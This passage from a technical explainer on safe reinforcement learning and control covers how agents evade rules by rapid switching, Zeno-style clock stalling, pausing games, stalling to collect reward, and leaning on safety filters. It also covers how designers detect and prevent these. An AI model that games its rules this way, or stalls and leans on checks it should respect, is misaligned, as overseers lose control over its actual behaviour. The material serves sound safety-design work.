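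Properly enforced limits on states survive alternation. If the designers really want to keep the boat out of the middle of the channel, they can forbid those positions, and no sequence of headings will get past a filter that enforces the rule. They can also treat the boat's average velocity over the past minute as part of its state and limit that. (Checking software tool calls one at a time leaves a related gap, although the effects of tool calls accumulate instead of averaging out.)

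The real path can still slightly break a state limit if designers check only the blended plan. Sager and colleagues tested a problem with three actions in which one variable had to stay at or above 0.4. The blended plan obeyed this limit, but the real path broke it by 0.063 with ten switching intervals and by only 0.0002 with 2,560. A small margin in the plan would cover such errors.

Rules that permit an action only in certain states need more care. Hahn, Kirches and colleagues, in *Decomposition and approximation for PDE-constrained mixed-integer optimal control*, show that sum-up rounding can choose an action just after the system enters a region where the rule forbids it, because the action has so far run for less total time than planned. Shorter intervals shorten this violation but don't make it less severe. They prevent it by choosing only among actions that the plan uses in the current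 interval. An action mask that checks the actual state at every step would also prevent it.

### Rapid switching in trained agents

Trained controllers often switch rapidly between actions even when no rule gives them a reason to. This can greatly shorten the life of machine components, according to *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026). In heating and ventilation systems, it wears out valves and dampers, according to *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026). In *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey found that smoother policies reduced equipment switching in such systems by 60%.

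Much of this oscillation does not seem to increase the agent's reward. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) used two standard learning algorithms to train agents on five simulated tasks, such as walking and landing a spacecraft. They measured the high-frequency content of each agent's actions, excluding the random variation that agents use to explore. They then trained agents with an added penalty on the difference between successive actions, and steadily increased the penalty during training.

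In all ten combinations of task and algorithm, the penalized agents oscillated less and earned at least as much reward on average. With one algorithm, the oscillation score of a simulated four-legged robot fell from 2.29 to 0.56, while its average reward rose from 3,656 to 4,251. If the oscillation had been earning much reward, removing most of it should have lowered the total. Ahn and colleagues name unstable training and noisy observations as causes. (A safety filter can also cause chattering, by repeatedly correcting a policy that pushes against a limit.)

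The penalty on successive actions comes from CAPS, an earlier method by Mysore and colleagues that also penalizes a policy for acting differently in nearly identical states. In these tests, CAPS lowered a walking robot's oscillation score from 1.68 to 0.51 with one algorithm, without reducing its reward, but with the other algorithm it left the four-legged robot's score almost unchanged, at 2.26.

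In other systems, fast switching accompanies better performance. *Athena-WBC* (2026) describes a humanoid robot controller that learned to track movements. Training it without smoothness penalties improved its success rate but added jitter at 8 to 25 cycles per second. The high-frequency share of its actions was 0.063, compared with 0.009 for a baseline controller. The jitter may not have caused the improvement, because the controller also made larger slow movements without the penalties. For building control, *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* suggests that oscillation may bring minimal short-term gains.

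To test whether an agent gains reward by switching between actions, designers can smooth the trained policy's actions and run it again. If the reward stays the same, the switching was probably an artifact of training. If the reward falls, the switching may have been useful, but smoothing also delays the agent's reactions, which could lower the reward by itself.

### Limits on switching

The most direct remedy is a minimum dwell time. If the boat must hold each heading for 10 seconds, every leg carries it about 7 meters sideways, so it no longer fits in a channel 5 meters wide. In general, a minimum dwell time of D seconds requires a channel at least 0.71D meters wide, however the boat times its turns.

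Chen and Lazar (2020), in *An Efficient MPC Algorithm For Switched Systems with Minimum Dwell Time Constraints*, derive a general version for sum-up rounding. With n actions and a dwell time D, an action's total time may differ from the plan by up to

(n − 1)(D + Δt).

A finer time grid shrinks Δt but leaves D unchanged, so this limit never approaches zero. Some plans do better than this upper limit. For example, a plan that uses only one action needs no switching and loses nothing. *Mixed-Integer Optimal Control under Minimum Dwell Time Constraints* provides tight limits and a version of sum-up rounding that respects dwell times.

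The same error also affects legitimate plans. Chen and Lazar warn that a plan feasible as a blend may become infeasible, so they must assume that the dwell time is short enough to avoid this. In *An Efficient Mixed-Integer Formulation and an Iterative Method for Optimal Control*, Abbasi-Esfeden, Nurkanovic and colleagues (2025) note that imposing dwell times during rounding can produce poor results for some systems. They optimize the order and duration of the actions with the dwell time built in.

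A dwell time can also make an agent less safe by delaying its reactions. The cart from the earlier examples needs 4 meters to stop from a speed of 4 meters per second. If it has just committed to coasting for one second, it needs 8 meters.

Hysteresis makes switching depend on distance instead of time. A thermostat uses it when it lets a room cool by a degree before turning the heating back on. If the boat may turn back only after straying 1 meter from the center line, each leg across the 2-meter band takes about 2.8 seconds. This ends the rapid switching and reduces wear on the rudder, but the boat still goes straight down any channel wider than 2 meters. Hysteresis therefore blocks the forbidden result only if the band is too wide for the agent's surroundings.

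A rate limit restricts how quickly an action can change. It suits continuous commands such as force, but it can conflict with a mask. If the boat can turn by at most 30° per second, it must pass through forbidden headings to get from one permitted heading to the other, so it has to keep its first heading until it reaches the bank. Rate limits also slow emergency responses. If the cart's brakes take one second to reach full strength at a steady rate, its stopping distance from 4 meters per second grows from 4 meters to about 5.9. A safety filter has to include the extra distance in its stopping rule.

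Designers can also penalize switching. Caponigro and colleagues add ε × TV to the quantity the controller minimizes, where TV is the total variation of its actions. For an on-off control, TV is the number of switches. Infinitely many switches would then incur an infinite penalty, so the best control no longer chatters. They prove that the loss in performance approaches zero as ε does. Their theorem assumes that the available velocities already form a convex set, so it doesn't cover the boat.

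For the boat, suppose the designers deduct 1 point per second for each meter of distance from the center line and c points for each turn. With legs of length τ seconds, centered on the line, the average distance is about 0.18τ meters, so the total cost per second is

0.18τ + c/τ.

This is lowest when τ, the time between turns, is the square root of c/0.18, where c is the penalty per turn. With a penalty of 0.01 points, the boat turns about every 0.24 seconds, and a penalty 100 times as large makes the time between turns only ten times as long. Penalizing turns therefore makes the boat zigzag more slowly and lose more points, but it will keep zigzagging if progress down the channel earns enough.

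How well a penalty deters alternation also depends on its form. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* considers two penalties on the size of each change in action: |Δa| and log(1 + |Δa|), which tolerates occasional large adjustments. Switching from −1 to 1 incurs a penalty of 2 with the linear form and about 1.1 with the logarithmic form, so the logarithmic form does less to deter an agent from switching repeatedly between extremes.

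Ahn and colleagues cite earlier findings that penalizing action changes through the reward can instead increase oscillation when rewards are rare. They also tested LipsNet++, a method that limits how sharply a policy responds to changes in its inputs. With one algorithm, LipsNet++ made the control of a simulated lander smoother but reduced the average reward from 221 to 135.

### How chattering appears in logs

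A log of a chattering agent's actions shows no violations, because the rule permits each action. Designers can detect the chattering by counting switches per second or by computing the log's frequency spectrum, which shows how much of the variation in actions occurs at each frequency. *Athena-WBC* used such a spectrum to identify its controller's jitter. The boat's spectrum would peak at 5 cycles per second, because a left leg and a right leg together take 0.2 seconds.

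Rapid alternation between actions can be an exploit or an artifact of training, and a running average of the actions' effects helps show which. Over any full second, the boat's average direction is straight down the channel, which the designers wanted to prevent, so its alternation is an exploit. If the agent could have produced the same average directly with a permitted action, the alternation doesn't bypass the rule.

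A log that records too slowly can miss the switching entirely. If the boat's log records the heading every 0.2 seconds, it captures the same point of each zigzag, so every entry might be "left." The recorded positions would still show the boat going straight. The headings would show the switching only if the log took more than ten readings per second or recorded every change of heading.

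## Can an agent satisfy a rule by keeping time from passing?

In a mathematical model, an agent can switch between actions at ever shorter intervals, so that infinitely many switches fit into a finite period. Control theorists call this Zeno behavior, after the Greek philosopher Zeno of Elea, who argued that a runner can never finish a course because he must first cover half of it, then half of what remains, and so on. A model that advances one event at a time never gets past the end of that period, so it may never reach the moment when the agent would have broken a rule.

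### Infinitely many events in a finite time

Let t₀, t₁, t₂, … be the times of successive events, such as switches or collisions. Panagou, Turpin and Kumar (2014), in *Decentralized Goal Assignment and Trajectory Generation in Multi-Robot Networks*, define a sequence of switches as Zeno if the gaps between them add up to a finite total:

Σ (tₙ₊₁ − tₙ) < ∞.

The standard example is a bouncing ball that loses energy. Suppose it keeps half its speed at each bounce. The length of each flight is proportional to the ball's speed, so if the first flight lasts 1 second, the next ones last 0.5 seconds, 0.25 seconds and so on. After n flights, the elapsed time is

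1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 − 2^(1−n) seconds.

After 20 flights, the total time is about two millionths of a second short of 2 seconds. A simulator that jumps from bounce to bounce therefore never reaches 2 seconds.

A real ball comes to rest. *Dynamics and Optimal Control of State-Triggered Affine Hybrid Systems* (Clark, 2024) extends the model with a period in which the ball lies still. Without this period, the simulator produces no state at 3 seconds, so no check of its output can find a violation at that time. The careless cruise-control proof described earlier had a similar flaw, because its model left out the states in which the car was speeding.

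Clark distinguishes this behavior from "blocking," also known as chattering Zeno, in which infinitely many events happen at a single instant. Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on at 20° or below and off at 20° or above. At exactly 20°, the model switches between on and off forever and no time passes. With the ball, some time passes between consecutive bounces, but less each time.

### When the best policy is Zeno

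Optimization can favor Zeno behavior even when nobody is trying to evade a rule. One example is Fuller's problem, the task from the previous section of bringing a moving object to rest at a target. Lokutsievskiy and Zelikin (2025), in *Finsler and sub-Finsler geodesics with chattering*, state it precisely. The object has position x, measured from the target, and the controller sets its acceleration anywhere between −1 and 1. The aim is to minimize

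½ ∫ x² dt.

Unless the object starts at rest at the target, the best control brings it to rest at some finite time T. It switches between full acceleration in one direction and the other at the times

tₖ = T − τμᵏ, for k = 0, 1, 2, …,

where τ is the time remaining at the first switch and μ is about 0.242. The gaps between switches therefore shrink by a factor of about 4.13 each time. If 1 second remains at one switch, the next switches follow after gaps of 0.76, 0.18 and 0.04 seconds. Ten switches later, less than a millionth of a second remains.

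The reason is that the problem looks the same at every scale. If we multiply any path's durations and velocities by λ and its distances by λ², its accelerations don't change, so the new path is also allowed, and its cost is λ⁵ times the original. Because every path's cost changes by the same factor, a scaled copy of a best path is itself a best path. Along the best path, the object keeps arriving at smaller copies of its earlier states, and each time the best control repeats the earlier switches on a smaller scale.

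This chattering isn't chattering Zeno in Clark's sense, because every gap is longer than zero.

Clark and Oprea (2022), in *Optimality of Zeno Executions in Hybrid Systems*, found another case by adding a controller to the bouncing ball. The controller can push the ball up or down at any time, and the aim is to minimize half the square of the force, added up over time. Gravity and the ball's mass are both set to 1, and the ball must be motionless at height 1 at time 10. One plan is to apply no force while the ball bounces infinitely often and comes to rest, then lift it during the last 2.45 units of time. The total for this plan is about 1.63 wherever the ball starts, provided it comes to rest early enough.

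Clark and Oprea compared this Zeno plan numerically with plans with finitely many bounces. It performed best when the ball started near rest, but plans with three to five bounces did better when the ball started with more energy. The standard method for such problems, the hybrid maximum principle, fails for Zeno behavior, so an engineer who relied on it alone would miss the Zeno plan even when it is the best one.

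### Winning by stopping the clock

In both of these problems, time continues after the last event, and the controller does what its designers wanted. Trouble arises if time in the model never gets past a certain point. Suppose the cart from the earlier examples coasts at 1 meter per second toward a wall 4 meters away, and its rule is never to touch the wall. Its controller decides to coast for 2 seconds, then 1 second, then half a second, always choosing half the time left before impact. After each decision the cart is still short of the wall. A model that advances one decision at a time never reaches 4 seconds, so the controller obeys the rule in the model without ever braking, even though a real cart would hit the wall.

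Computer scientists study this problem with timed games, in which a controller plays against its environment. In every round, each player proposes an action and a delay, and the proposal with the shorter delay takes effect. Engineers can turn a winning strategy into a real controller only if the strategy doesn't win by keeping time from passing.

*The Element of Surprise in Timed Games* (de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues, 2003) gives a simple example. A controller has to keep a system in a safe region, and the environment can push it out only after a delay of 4 time units. The controller always proposes to do nothing, with a delay of zero. Its proposal takes effect every time, so the clock never moves and the system stays "safe" forever.

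### Receptive strategies and blame

An obvious repair is to require that the controller meet its goal and that time pass without limit. But the environment can also stop time, so no controller could guarantee a win. De Alfaro and colleagues consider an earlier rule that excuses the controller if it didn't cause time to stop, but still requires it to meet its goal. This works if the goal is to avoid a wall, but if the goal is to reach a charging station, the environment can win by stopping time before the cart gets there.

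Their own rule depends on whether time passes without limit. If it does, a player wins by meeting its goal. If it doesn't, a player wins by being blameless, which means that its proposals took effect only finitely often. In symbols, the set of runs that a player with goal Φ wins is

(Φ ∩ td) ∪ (Blameless \ td),

where td is the set of runs in which time passes without limit. If both players keep stopping the clock, neither wins.

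Designers can also allow only receptive strategies. A strategy is receptive if, whatever the opponent does, either time passes without limit or the player is blameless. The cart's halving strategy isn't receptive, because the controller makes every move and time never reaches 4 seconds. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Prabhu explain in *Timed Parity Games* (2010) that this restriction is equivalent to the blame rule, as long as both players have a receptive strategy.

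No program can run a game forever to check whether time keeps passing, so Chatterjee and colleagues add a clock that resets to zero after every unit of time and records a tick. The controller must meet its goal if the ticks continue forever, or its proposals must eventually stop taking effect if the ticks stop. This construction turns the timed game into a game on a finite graph, which standard algorithms can solve.

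Ever shorter delays can also be legitimate. Geeraerts, Herbreteau and colleagues (2025) describe a game where the controller can reach its goal as soon as a certain clock reads more than zero, but the environment can keep resetting that clock. The controller proposes to move after 1/2 a time unit, then 1/4, then 1/8. To keep the controller from reaching its goal, the environment has to act even sooner each time, which stops time from passing. The environment is then to blame, so the controller wins.

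Geeraerts and colleagues also found that a player can lose under the blame rule for waiting when it has no other choice. In their example, the controller has nothing to do until the environment produces one of two events, which must happen within 1 time unit. The rules still force the controller to propose delays, and these must add up to less than 1 time unit. The environment can let those delays take effect forever without producing an event. Time then never gets past the 1-unit limit, the controller gets the blame, and the environment wins. Under the researchers' revised rule, a player with no available action may pass, so the environment has to produce an event or take the blame.

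Even a receptive strategy may be impossible to carry out. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a controller that can avoid a bad state only by alternating between two locations. It must return to one location within 1 time unit of its last visit there, and to the other more than 1 time unit after its last visit there. Time passes normally, but the controller's margin for error shrinks with every cycle. If the margin starts at 0.5 time units and the timing can be off by 0.001, the controller may fail within about 500 cycles. Chatterjee and colleagues show how to find strategies that tolerate a fixed timing error, when such strategies exist.

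### Pausing and stalling

A learner that acts in fixed time steps can't be literallyZeno, because it can't take infinitely many actions in a finite time. If the cart's policy acts every 0.1 seconds, it makes 40 decisions in the 4 seconds before the cart hits the wall.

A controller that acts in fixed time steps can only approximate infinite switching, but the approximation may be good enough. In *Chattering Phenomenon in Quantum Optimal Control*, Robin, Boscain and colleagues (2023) studied a quantum system whose best control resembles the one in Fuller's problem. When they ran a numerical optimizer with time divided into 400 equal steps, its control switched erratically near the end, which an engineer could mistake for a numerical error. The optimizer did reasonably well with far fewer steps, so very fast switching added little.

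An agent may be able to stop the game it is playing even if it can't stop time. In 2013, the programmer Tom Murphy built a program that played Nintendo games. It used a recording of human play to work out which numbers in the game's memory tend to go up, and searched for button presses that raised them. It played Tetris badly. It stacked pieces quickly for the few points each one earned and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, the program paused the game and left it paused.

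Pausing was useful in another game, *Bubble Bobble*. The program paused for about 1,000 frames, or roughly 17 seconds, until its search found a good sequence of moves, then resumed play and killed three monsters. Murphy suspected that the program's scoring counted pausing as modest progress because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the background music, kept rising.

An agent can also stall until its run ends. Suppose that finishing a delivery earns the cart 10 points, a crash costs 10, and a run that reaches its time limit earns nothing. If the cart would succeed with probability p, trying earns

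10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

points on average. Stalling earns 0, so it is the better choice whenever p is below one half. In Pan and colleagues' traffic experiment, the car that stopped on the ramp also gained by waiting, though its reward was for average speed and not for avoiding a crash.

Discounting gives agents another reason to delay. Many learning algorithms give later rewards less weight, for example by multiplying them by 0.99 for every step of delay. A penalty of 10 points that arrives 100 steps later counts for only about 3.7. An agent that can't avoid a penalty therefore gains by postponing it.

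Rules that measure time in the agent's own steps leave a related gap. Suppose a software agent must wait ten steps before it retries a failed login. It can take ten trivial steps in a second and try again. If it must stop within ten steps of an alarm, it can choose steps that each take an hour. In both cases the agent obeys the rule as written, but the number of steps is a poor measure of how much time has passed.

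The evidence for stalling in recent AI agents is thin. A student experiment in Wheeler and Lofwall's *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP* comes close. They trained a small controller to direct a language model that repaired code, choosing at each step whether to run tests, end the attempt or do something else. When they rewarded the controller for intermediate steps, it ended the attempt in 4% of its choices, compared with 19% under a reward that took costs into account. Its attempts lasted 14.5 steps on average instead of 5.2, and it ran tests much more often. None of its repairs passed the held-out tests in any of five training runs. They set out to demonstrate this kind of gaming in a minimal setting, and the controller wasn't evading a safety rule, but the result shows that an agent may avoid finishing if it earns reward for continuing.

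### Requiring progress

Designers can require progress, but no finite run can violate a rule such as "the cart must eventually deliver its load," because the delivery could always come later. Adding a ten-minute deadline fixes this, and a simple monitor can check whether the cart meets it.

The deadline has to be set by a clock that the agent can't pause or reset. A referee could end every Tetris game after ten minutes of real time and count a paused game as a loss. Masking the pause button would also work, but in some games the same button starts play, so the mask would have to depend on the game's state.

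A penalty for unfinished runs makes stalling less attractive but can encourage risky attempts. If an unfinished delivery costs c points, the cart does better by trying whenever

p > (10 − c)/20.

With a penalty of 6 points, the cart will attempt deliveries that have nearly an 80% chance of ending in a crash. If the penalty exceeds 10, a cart that can't finish in time scores higher by crashing on purpose. Designers can reduce the incentive to risk or cause a crash by letting the agent hand the task to a person for a small deduction. If the deduction is 2 points, the cart attempts a delivery only when its chance of success is above 40%, and otherwise asks for help.

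A minimum dwell time keeps the agent's own switching from becoming Zeno, but it doesn't control events in the agent's surroundings. Clark points out that engineers can easily impose a minimum gap between events that follow a schedule, but not between events that depend on the system's state. A ball, for example, bounces whenever it reaches the floor. A simulator's designers therefore have to specify what happens after infinitely many bounces, or detect when simulated time has stopped advancing and reject the run.

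If an agent misses a deadline because it is waiting for a person's approval, it shouldn't lose points. But if the clock stops whenever the agent asks for approval, it can stall by asking for approval it doesn't need. One compromise, suggested by Geeraerts and colleagues' revised rule, is to stop the clock only when the agent has nothing else useful to do.

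## What do agents learn to do with a filter that corrects their actions?

When a filter corrects an agent's actions during training, the agent earns the reward for the corrected action. It can therefore score well without learning to stay within the safety limit itself. How much it comes to rely on the filter depends on how the filter changes actions and which action the learning update uses.

### Masking, replacement and projection

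If the agent chooses from a finite list, an action mask sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1:

π′(a|s) = φ(s, a)π(a|s) / Σ φ(s, b)π(b|s).

Here π(a|s) is the probability the policy assigns to action a in state s, φ is the safety function (1 for permitted actions, 0 for the rest), and the sum runs over all actions b. Suppose a cart's policy would accelerate 50% of the time, coast 30% and brake 20%. If the mask forbids accelerating, the cart coasts 60% of the time and brakes 40%.

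For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues scale the range of possible proposals down to the permitted range. If the agent can propose any force from −5 to 5 but only forces from −1 to 1 are permitted, a proposal of 5 becomes 1 and a proposal of 2.5 becomes 0.5, so different proposals still have different effects. Their formula requires both ranges to be boxes with the same center, so the permitted range may leave out some safe actions.

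With replacement, the filter swaps each forbidden action the agent proposes for a random permitted action or one chosen by a fallback controller. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) points out that the new action may be so different from the proposed one that the agent can't complete its task.

Projection avoids this by executing the permitted action closest to the proposal a:

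ã = argmin ‖b − a‖², over all b with φ(s, b) = 1.

In one dimension, projection clips the proposal to the permitted range, which concentrates actions at the limit. If the largest permitted force is 1 and the agent samples its proposals from a bell curve centered on 1, about half of the executed forces will be exactly 1.

When a filter replaces or projects an action, the executed action ã may differ from the proposed action a, so designers must choose which to use in the learning update. They can credit the reward to the proposed action, with or without a penalty for needing a correction. They can also credit it to the executed action, or make two updates, one for the penalized proposal and one for the executed action.

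Crediting the executed action accurately records what happened, but some algorithms assume that their data come from the current policy, which didn't choose that action. Krasowski and colleagues tested one such algorithm on a simulated drone. Random replacement changed 2% of the trained agent's actions when the updates had used the proposed action, and 82% when they had used the executed one.

### Action aliasing

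Suppose again that only forces from −1 to 1 are permitted. A projection filter turns proposals of 1.5 and 5 into 1, so both lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025). A learner that judges proposals only by their results has no reason to prefer any one of 1, 1.5 and 5 to the others.

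Aliasing can also trap the agent at a poor action. Many algorithms improve a policy by estimating how the reward would change if the proposal changed slightly. If the best force is 0.3 and the policy proposes 5, a change to 4.9 doesn't affect the reward, because the filter corrects both proposals to 1. The learner then gets no signal to move toward 0.3.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the size of the correction:

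penalty = w‖a − ã‖².

With a weight w of 0.1, a proposal of 1.5 loses 0.025 points and a proposal of 5 loses 1.6, so training now favors the milder one. For a proposal a above the limit of 1, the slope of the penalty is 2w(a − 1), so the penalty pushes extreme proposals back more strongly than slight excesses. A constant penalty for every correction would favor permitted proposals over forbidden ones but would still penalize 1.5 and 5 equally.

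Because the learner adds up rewards over time, the penalty also discourages actions that lead to corrections later, so an agent may learn to turn away from a limit early. This helps if the best behavior stays well inside the limit, but it lowers performance if the best behavior follows the limit closely.

### Is the filter part of the environment or part of the policy?

Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of building a projection filter into actor-critic algorithms. These algorithms train two neural networks, an actor that proposes actions and a critic that predicts total future reward. Training shifts the actor's proposals in whatever direction raises the critic's prediction.

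Designers can treat the filter as part of the environment, so that the critic learns the results of each proposed action after any correction. If the critic is accurate, its estimates are flat beyond the filter's limit, because proposals corrected to the same action have the same results. If it is inaccurate, its estimates may still slope in a useful direction there.

The alternative is to make the filter the last step of the policy. The critic then learns from executed actions, and the actor's update passes backward through the filter's projection. In one dimension, the projection has slope 1 inside the permitted range and 0 outside it, so when the actor proposes an action outside the range, the actor's update is zero, however accurate the critic is.

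The researchers prove that the best achievable reward is the same either way. For some algorithms that choose actions randomly, even the individual updates are identical. They then tested an algorithm without random choices, for which the approaches differ, on four simulated tasks. Treating the filter as part of the environment gave clearly better results on three of them:

| Task | Filter in environment | Filter in policy |
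|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 |
| Stabilizing a drone | −49.4 | −66.3 |
| Steering around obstacles | −34.2 | −51.3 |
| Running a building's battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −26.5 |

Penalizing corrections removed most of the gap. With the best penalty settings, the filter-in-policy approach matched or beat the other approach on every task, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

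Penalties did not always help. With an algorithm that chooses actions randomly, the pendulum agent needed 170 corrections per run without a penalty and scored −177. A penalty weight of 0.5 cut corrections to about one every two runs and raised the score to −25, but with a weight of 2 the score fell back to −156. On the obstacle task, where the shortest safe path runs close to the obstacles, a weight of 1 raised the number of corrections from 57 to 100 per run and lowered the score from −19 to −50. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing progress against safety.

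### Letting the filter steer

The cart from the earlier examples shows how far an agent can depend on a filter. Its fastest safe run to a wall 16 meters away was full acceleration to the midpoint, then full braking. If the filter brakes when the slack reaches zero, the cart can make this run with a policy that always proposes full acceleration. The policy contains no information about the wall, so braking depends entirely on the filter. Without the filter, it would drive the cart into the wall at 8 meters per second.

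Penalizing the squared difference between the proposed and corrected accelerations would change what the cart learns. During the second half of the run, the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² and the filter brakes at 2 m/s², so the difference is 4 and its square is 16. A policy that starts braking at the midpoint on its own would finish just as quickly and incur no penalty.

Krasowski and colleagues measured how often trained agents rely on their filters. They trained agents to stabilize a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. No filtered agent violated the safety limits, but on the drone, three of the algorithms produced agents with violation rates of about 95% when they trained and flew without a filter.

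Filters that replaced unsafe actions with random permitted ones changed 8% of the trained drone agents' actions, averaged over the five algorithms. Filters that used a fallback controller changed 20%, and projection filters changed 37%. These agents had trained without a correction penalty. With a constant penalty, the rates fell to 6%, 4% and 24%. The effect on projection varied widely: the rate fell from 46% to 2% with one algorithm but stayed at 26% with another. (The researchers measured masking differently, so its figures aren't comparable.)

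The rate is probably high with projection partly because an agent loses little by proposing an action past the limit, since it gets the nearest permitted one. With random replacement, proposals of 1.5 and 5 also have the same expected result, but that result is usually worse than the agent could get by choosing a permitted action itself.

### Removing the filter, or adding it afterward

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) directly tested whether agents can do without the filter they trained with. The agents learned to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small four-rotor drone, along a figure eight. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure eight, so following the path exactly would have broken them. A perfect score was 250.

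Some agents trained without a filter. The others trained with a projection filter, a penalty on the squared size of each correction, and starting positions from which the filter could keep the drone safe. The researchers trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting positions, with and without the filter:

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200.2 | 222.1 |
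| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The agents that scored best with the filter lost 85% of their score when the researchers removed it. A stronger penalty prevented this loss on average and lowered scores by only a few points. But with a penalty weight of 10, scores varied far more without the filter than with it (a standard deviation of 50 points, compared with 14), so some flights probably still went badly. The stronger penalty taught agents to follow the path without the filter, but every version still broke the limits once it was gone.

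Adding a filter only after training cost the first group of agents about 10% of their score. They had learned to follow the path beyond the limits, and the filter interrupted them. Agents that had trained without a filter but with a well-chosen penalty for breaking the limits lost less, and their score of 210.3 under the filter was within 2% of the best in the table. The clearer benefit of filtering during training was safety while learning. The agents without a filter or a penalty broke the limits in 83% of training steps, compared with 0.2% for the filtered agents. (That figure wasn't zero because the researchers had softened the limits to make training more efficient.)

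On a real Crazyflie, the difference was larger. With a filter in place during flight, agents trained without one scored 263.5 out of 375, and those trained with one scored up to 316.1. However, agents trained with only a penalty for violations reached 311.7.

In other tasks, adding a filter after training does no harm. Kochdumper and colleagues trained an agent to drive a simulated car without a filter and tested it in 2,000 traffic scenarios. It collided with other vehicles in 10 of them and reached its goal in 1,907. With a projection filter, it had no collisions and reached its goal in 1,925. They also tested a model race car whose agent had trained without a filter. It crashed into an obstacle without the filter, but with it, the car went around the obstacle and reached its goal. The driving agent already avoided collisions in 99.5% of scenarios, so it needed little correction that might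 disrupt what it had learned, whereas the drone's task led it out of bounds on every lap.

### Why filters cause chattering

The drone experiments used a model predictive safety filter. At every step, the filter uses a model of the drone to search for a sequence of commands that keeps the drone within the limits and brings it to a region where a fallback controller can keep it safe. It chooses the sequence whose first command is closest to the agent's proposal and executes only that command.

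The standard safety filter checks safety many steps ahead but minimizes only the current correction. If a controller steers a drone toward a limit, the filter passes its commands unchanged as long as a safe continuation exists. Then it has to make a large correction, which may push the drone back. From there the controller's next command is safe again, so the filter passes it and the drone returns to the limit. This interaction between the controller and the filter makes the drone oscillate, which is called chattering.

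Abrupt commands can weaken the filter's guarantee as well as performance, because the proof assumes a bound on the model's errors and engineers may not have tested the model with such commands.

In an earlier paper, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, changed the filter to minimize a weighted sum of the corrections over the next M steps:

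Σ wⱼ‖pⱼ − uⱼ‖², for j = 0 to M − 1,

where pⱼ is the command the filter expects the controller to propose j steps ahead, and uⱼ is the command the filter plans to execute. With M = 1, this is the standard filter. With a larger M, the filter can make a small correction early to avoid a large one later. The researchers used weights of 0.85ʲ, so later corrections counted for less.

In a test of the filter on a real Crazyflie drone, the controller tried to fly 1.5 meters to each side of a center point, but the limits allowed only 0.75 meters. With the standard filter, the drone swung back and forth by an average of 16.3 centimeters near the limit. With M = 10, the swing fell to 3.6 centimeters, and the largest correction fell from 0.46 to 0.30 meters. However, the filter intervened more often, in 194 of 497 steps instead of 76.

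The drone's controller followed a fixed formula, so its chattering did not depend on any learned reliance on the filter. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, which included two learned controllers, the new filter reduced the variation in commands by up to 73%. But the computation took about 60% longer with M = 10, and the filter has to predict what the controller will propose, which is difficult if the controller is a human pilot.

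The researchers also tried penalizing changes in the commands. On the real drone, this penalty smoothed the commands less than the ten-step filter did and led to corrections in 299 steps. In simulation, it also altered safe, fast movements.

Training with the filter also reduces chattering. In the 2024 simulations, a measure of how fast the drone's commands changed was 16.4 for agents trained without a filter or penalty. It fell to 7.5 for agents trained with the filter and a correction penalty of weight 1, and to 3.0 when the weight was 100. Penalizing violations without a filter reduced it nearly as much, to 3.2.

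### When reliance is harmless

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that dependence on a filter isn't a problem if the filter stays on after training. The theory supports them, because a sound filter's guarantee covers every policy, including one that always proposes full acceleration. Markgraf and colleagues' result also means that an agent with a filter can earn as much reward as one that chooses safe actions itself. Designers may prefer to leave safety to a component they can verify, so that the agent only has to learn the task.

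This argument holds only if the filter runs at every step, with the same limits as in training. If designers later tighten the limits or replace the filter, the safety guarantee may still hold, but the agent's performance may collapse because it learned to act with a different filter.

An agent that relies on the filter spends much of its time at the limit, so the filter must also work well there, which requires an accurate model. Krasowski and colleagues found that projecting an action onto the edge of the permitted set often leaves few permitted actions at the next step, so several unsafe proposals in a row can leave the agent no room to maneuver. Small numerical errors can then leave the filter's optimization without a solution. In that case, they recommend reusing an earlier solution or switching to a fallback controller.

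Corrections must also be harmless in themselves, which full braking isn't if the cart carries glassware.

Finally, an agent that relies on its filter provides no second layer of protection. Suppose the filter fails in one run out of 1,000. A cart that always proposes full acceleration will crash in every one of those runs. If the cart has learned to brake by itself and does so correctly 99% of the time, it will crash about once in 100,000 runs, provided the two kinds of failure are independent. Reliance is a much smaller concern for a simulated robot or a slow cart in an empty room than for a vehicle among people.

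### Corrections in the logs

Designers can't detect reliance on the filter from a log of executed actions alone, because proposals of 1.5 and 5 both appear as 1. They need to record the proposals too. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest counting the steps in which the correction exceeds some tolerance, such as 10% of the executed command, and measuring the largest correction and the total size of all corrections.

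The number of corrections can mislead without their sizes. On the real drone, the ten-step filter intervened about two and a half times as often as the standard one, but the total size of its corrections was 31% smaller. Frequent small corrections may mean that the filter is acting early or that the agent is following a limit closely, while frequent large ones suggest that the agent relies on the filter for control. The cart that always proposes full acceleration would need a correction in half of its steps, each as large as its motor and brakes allow.

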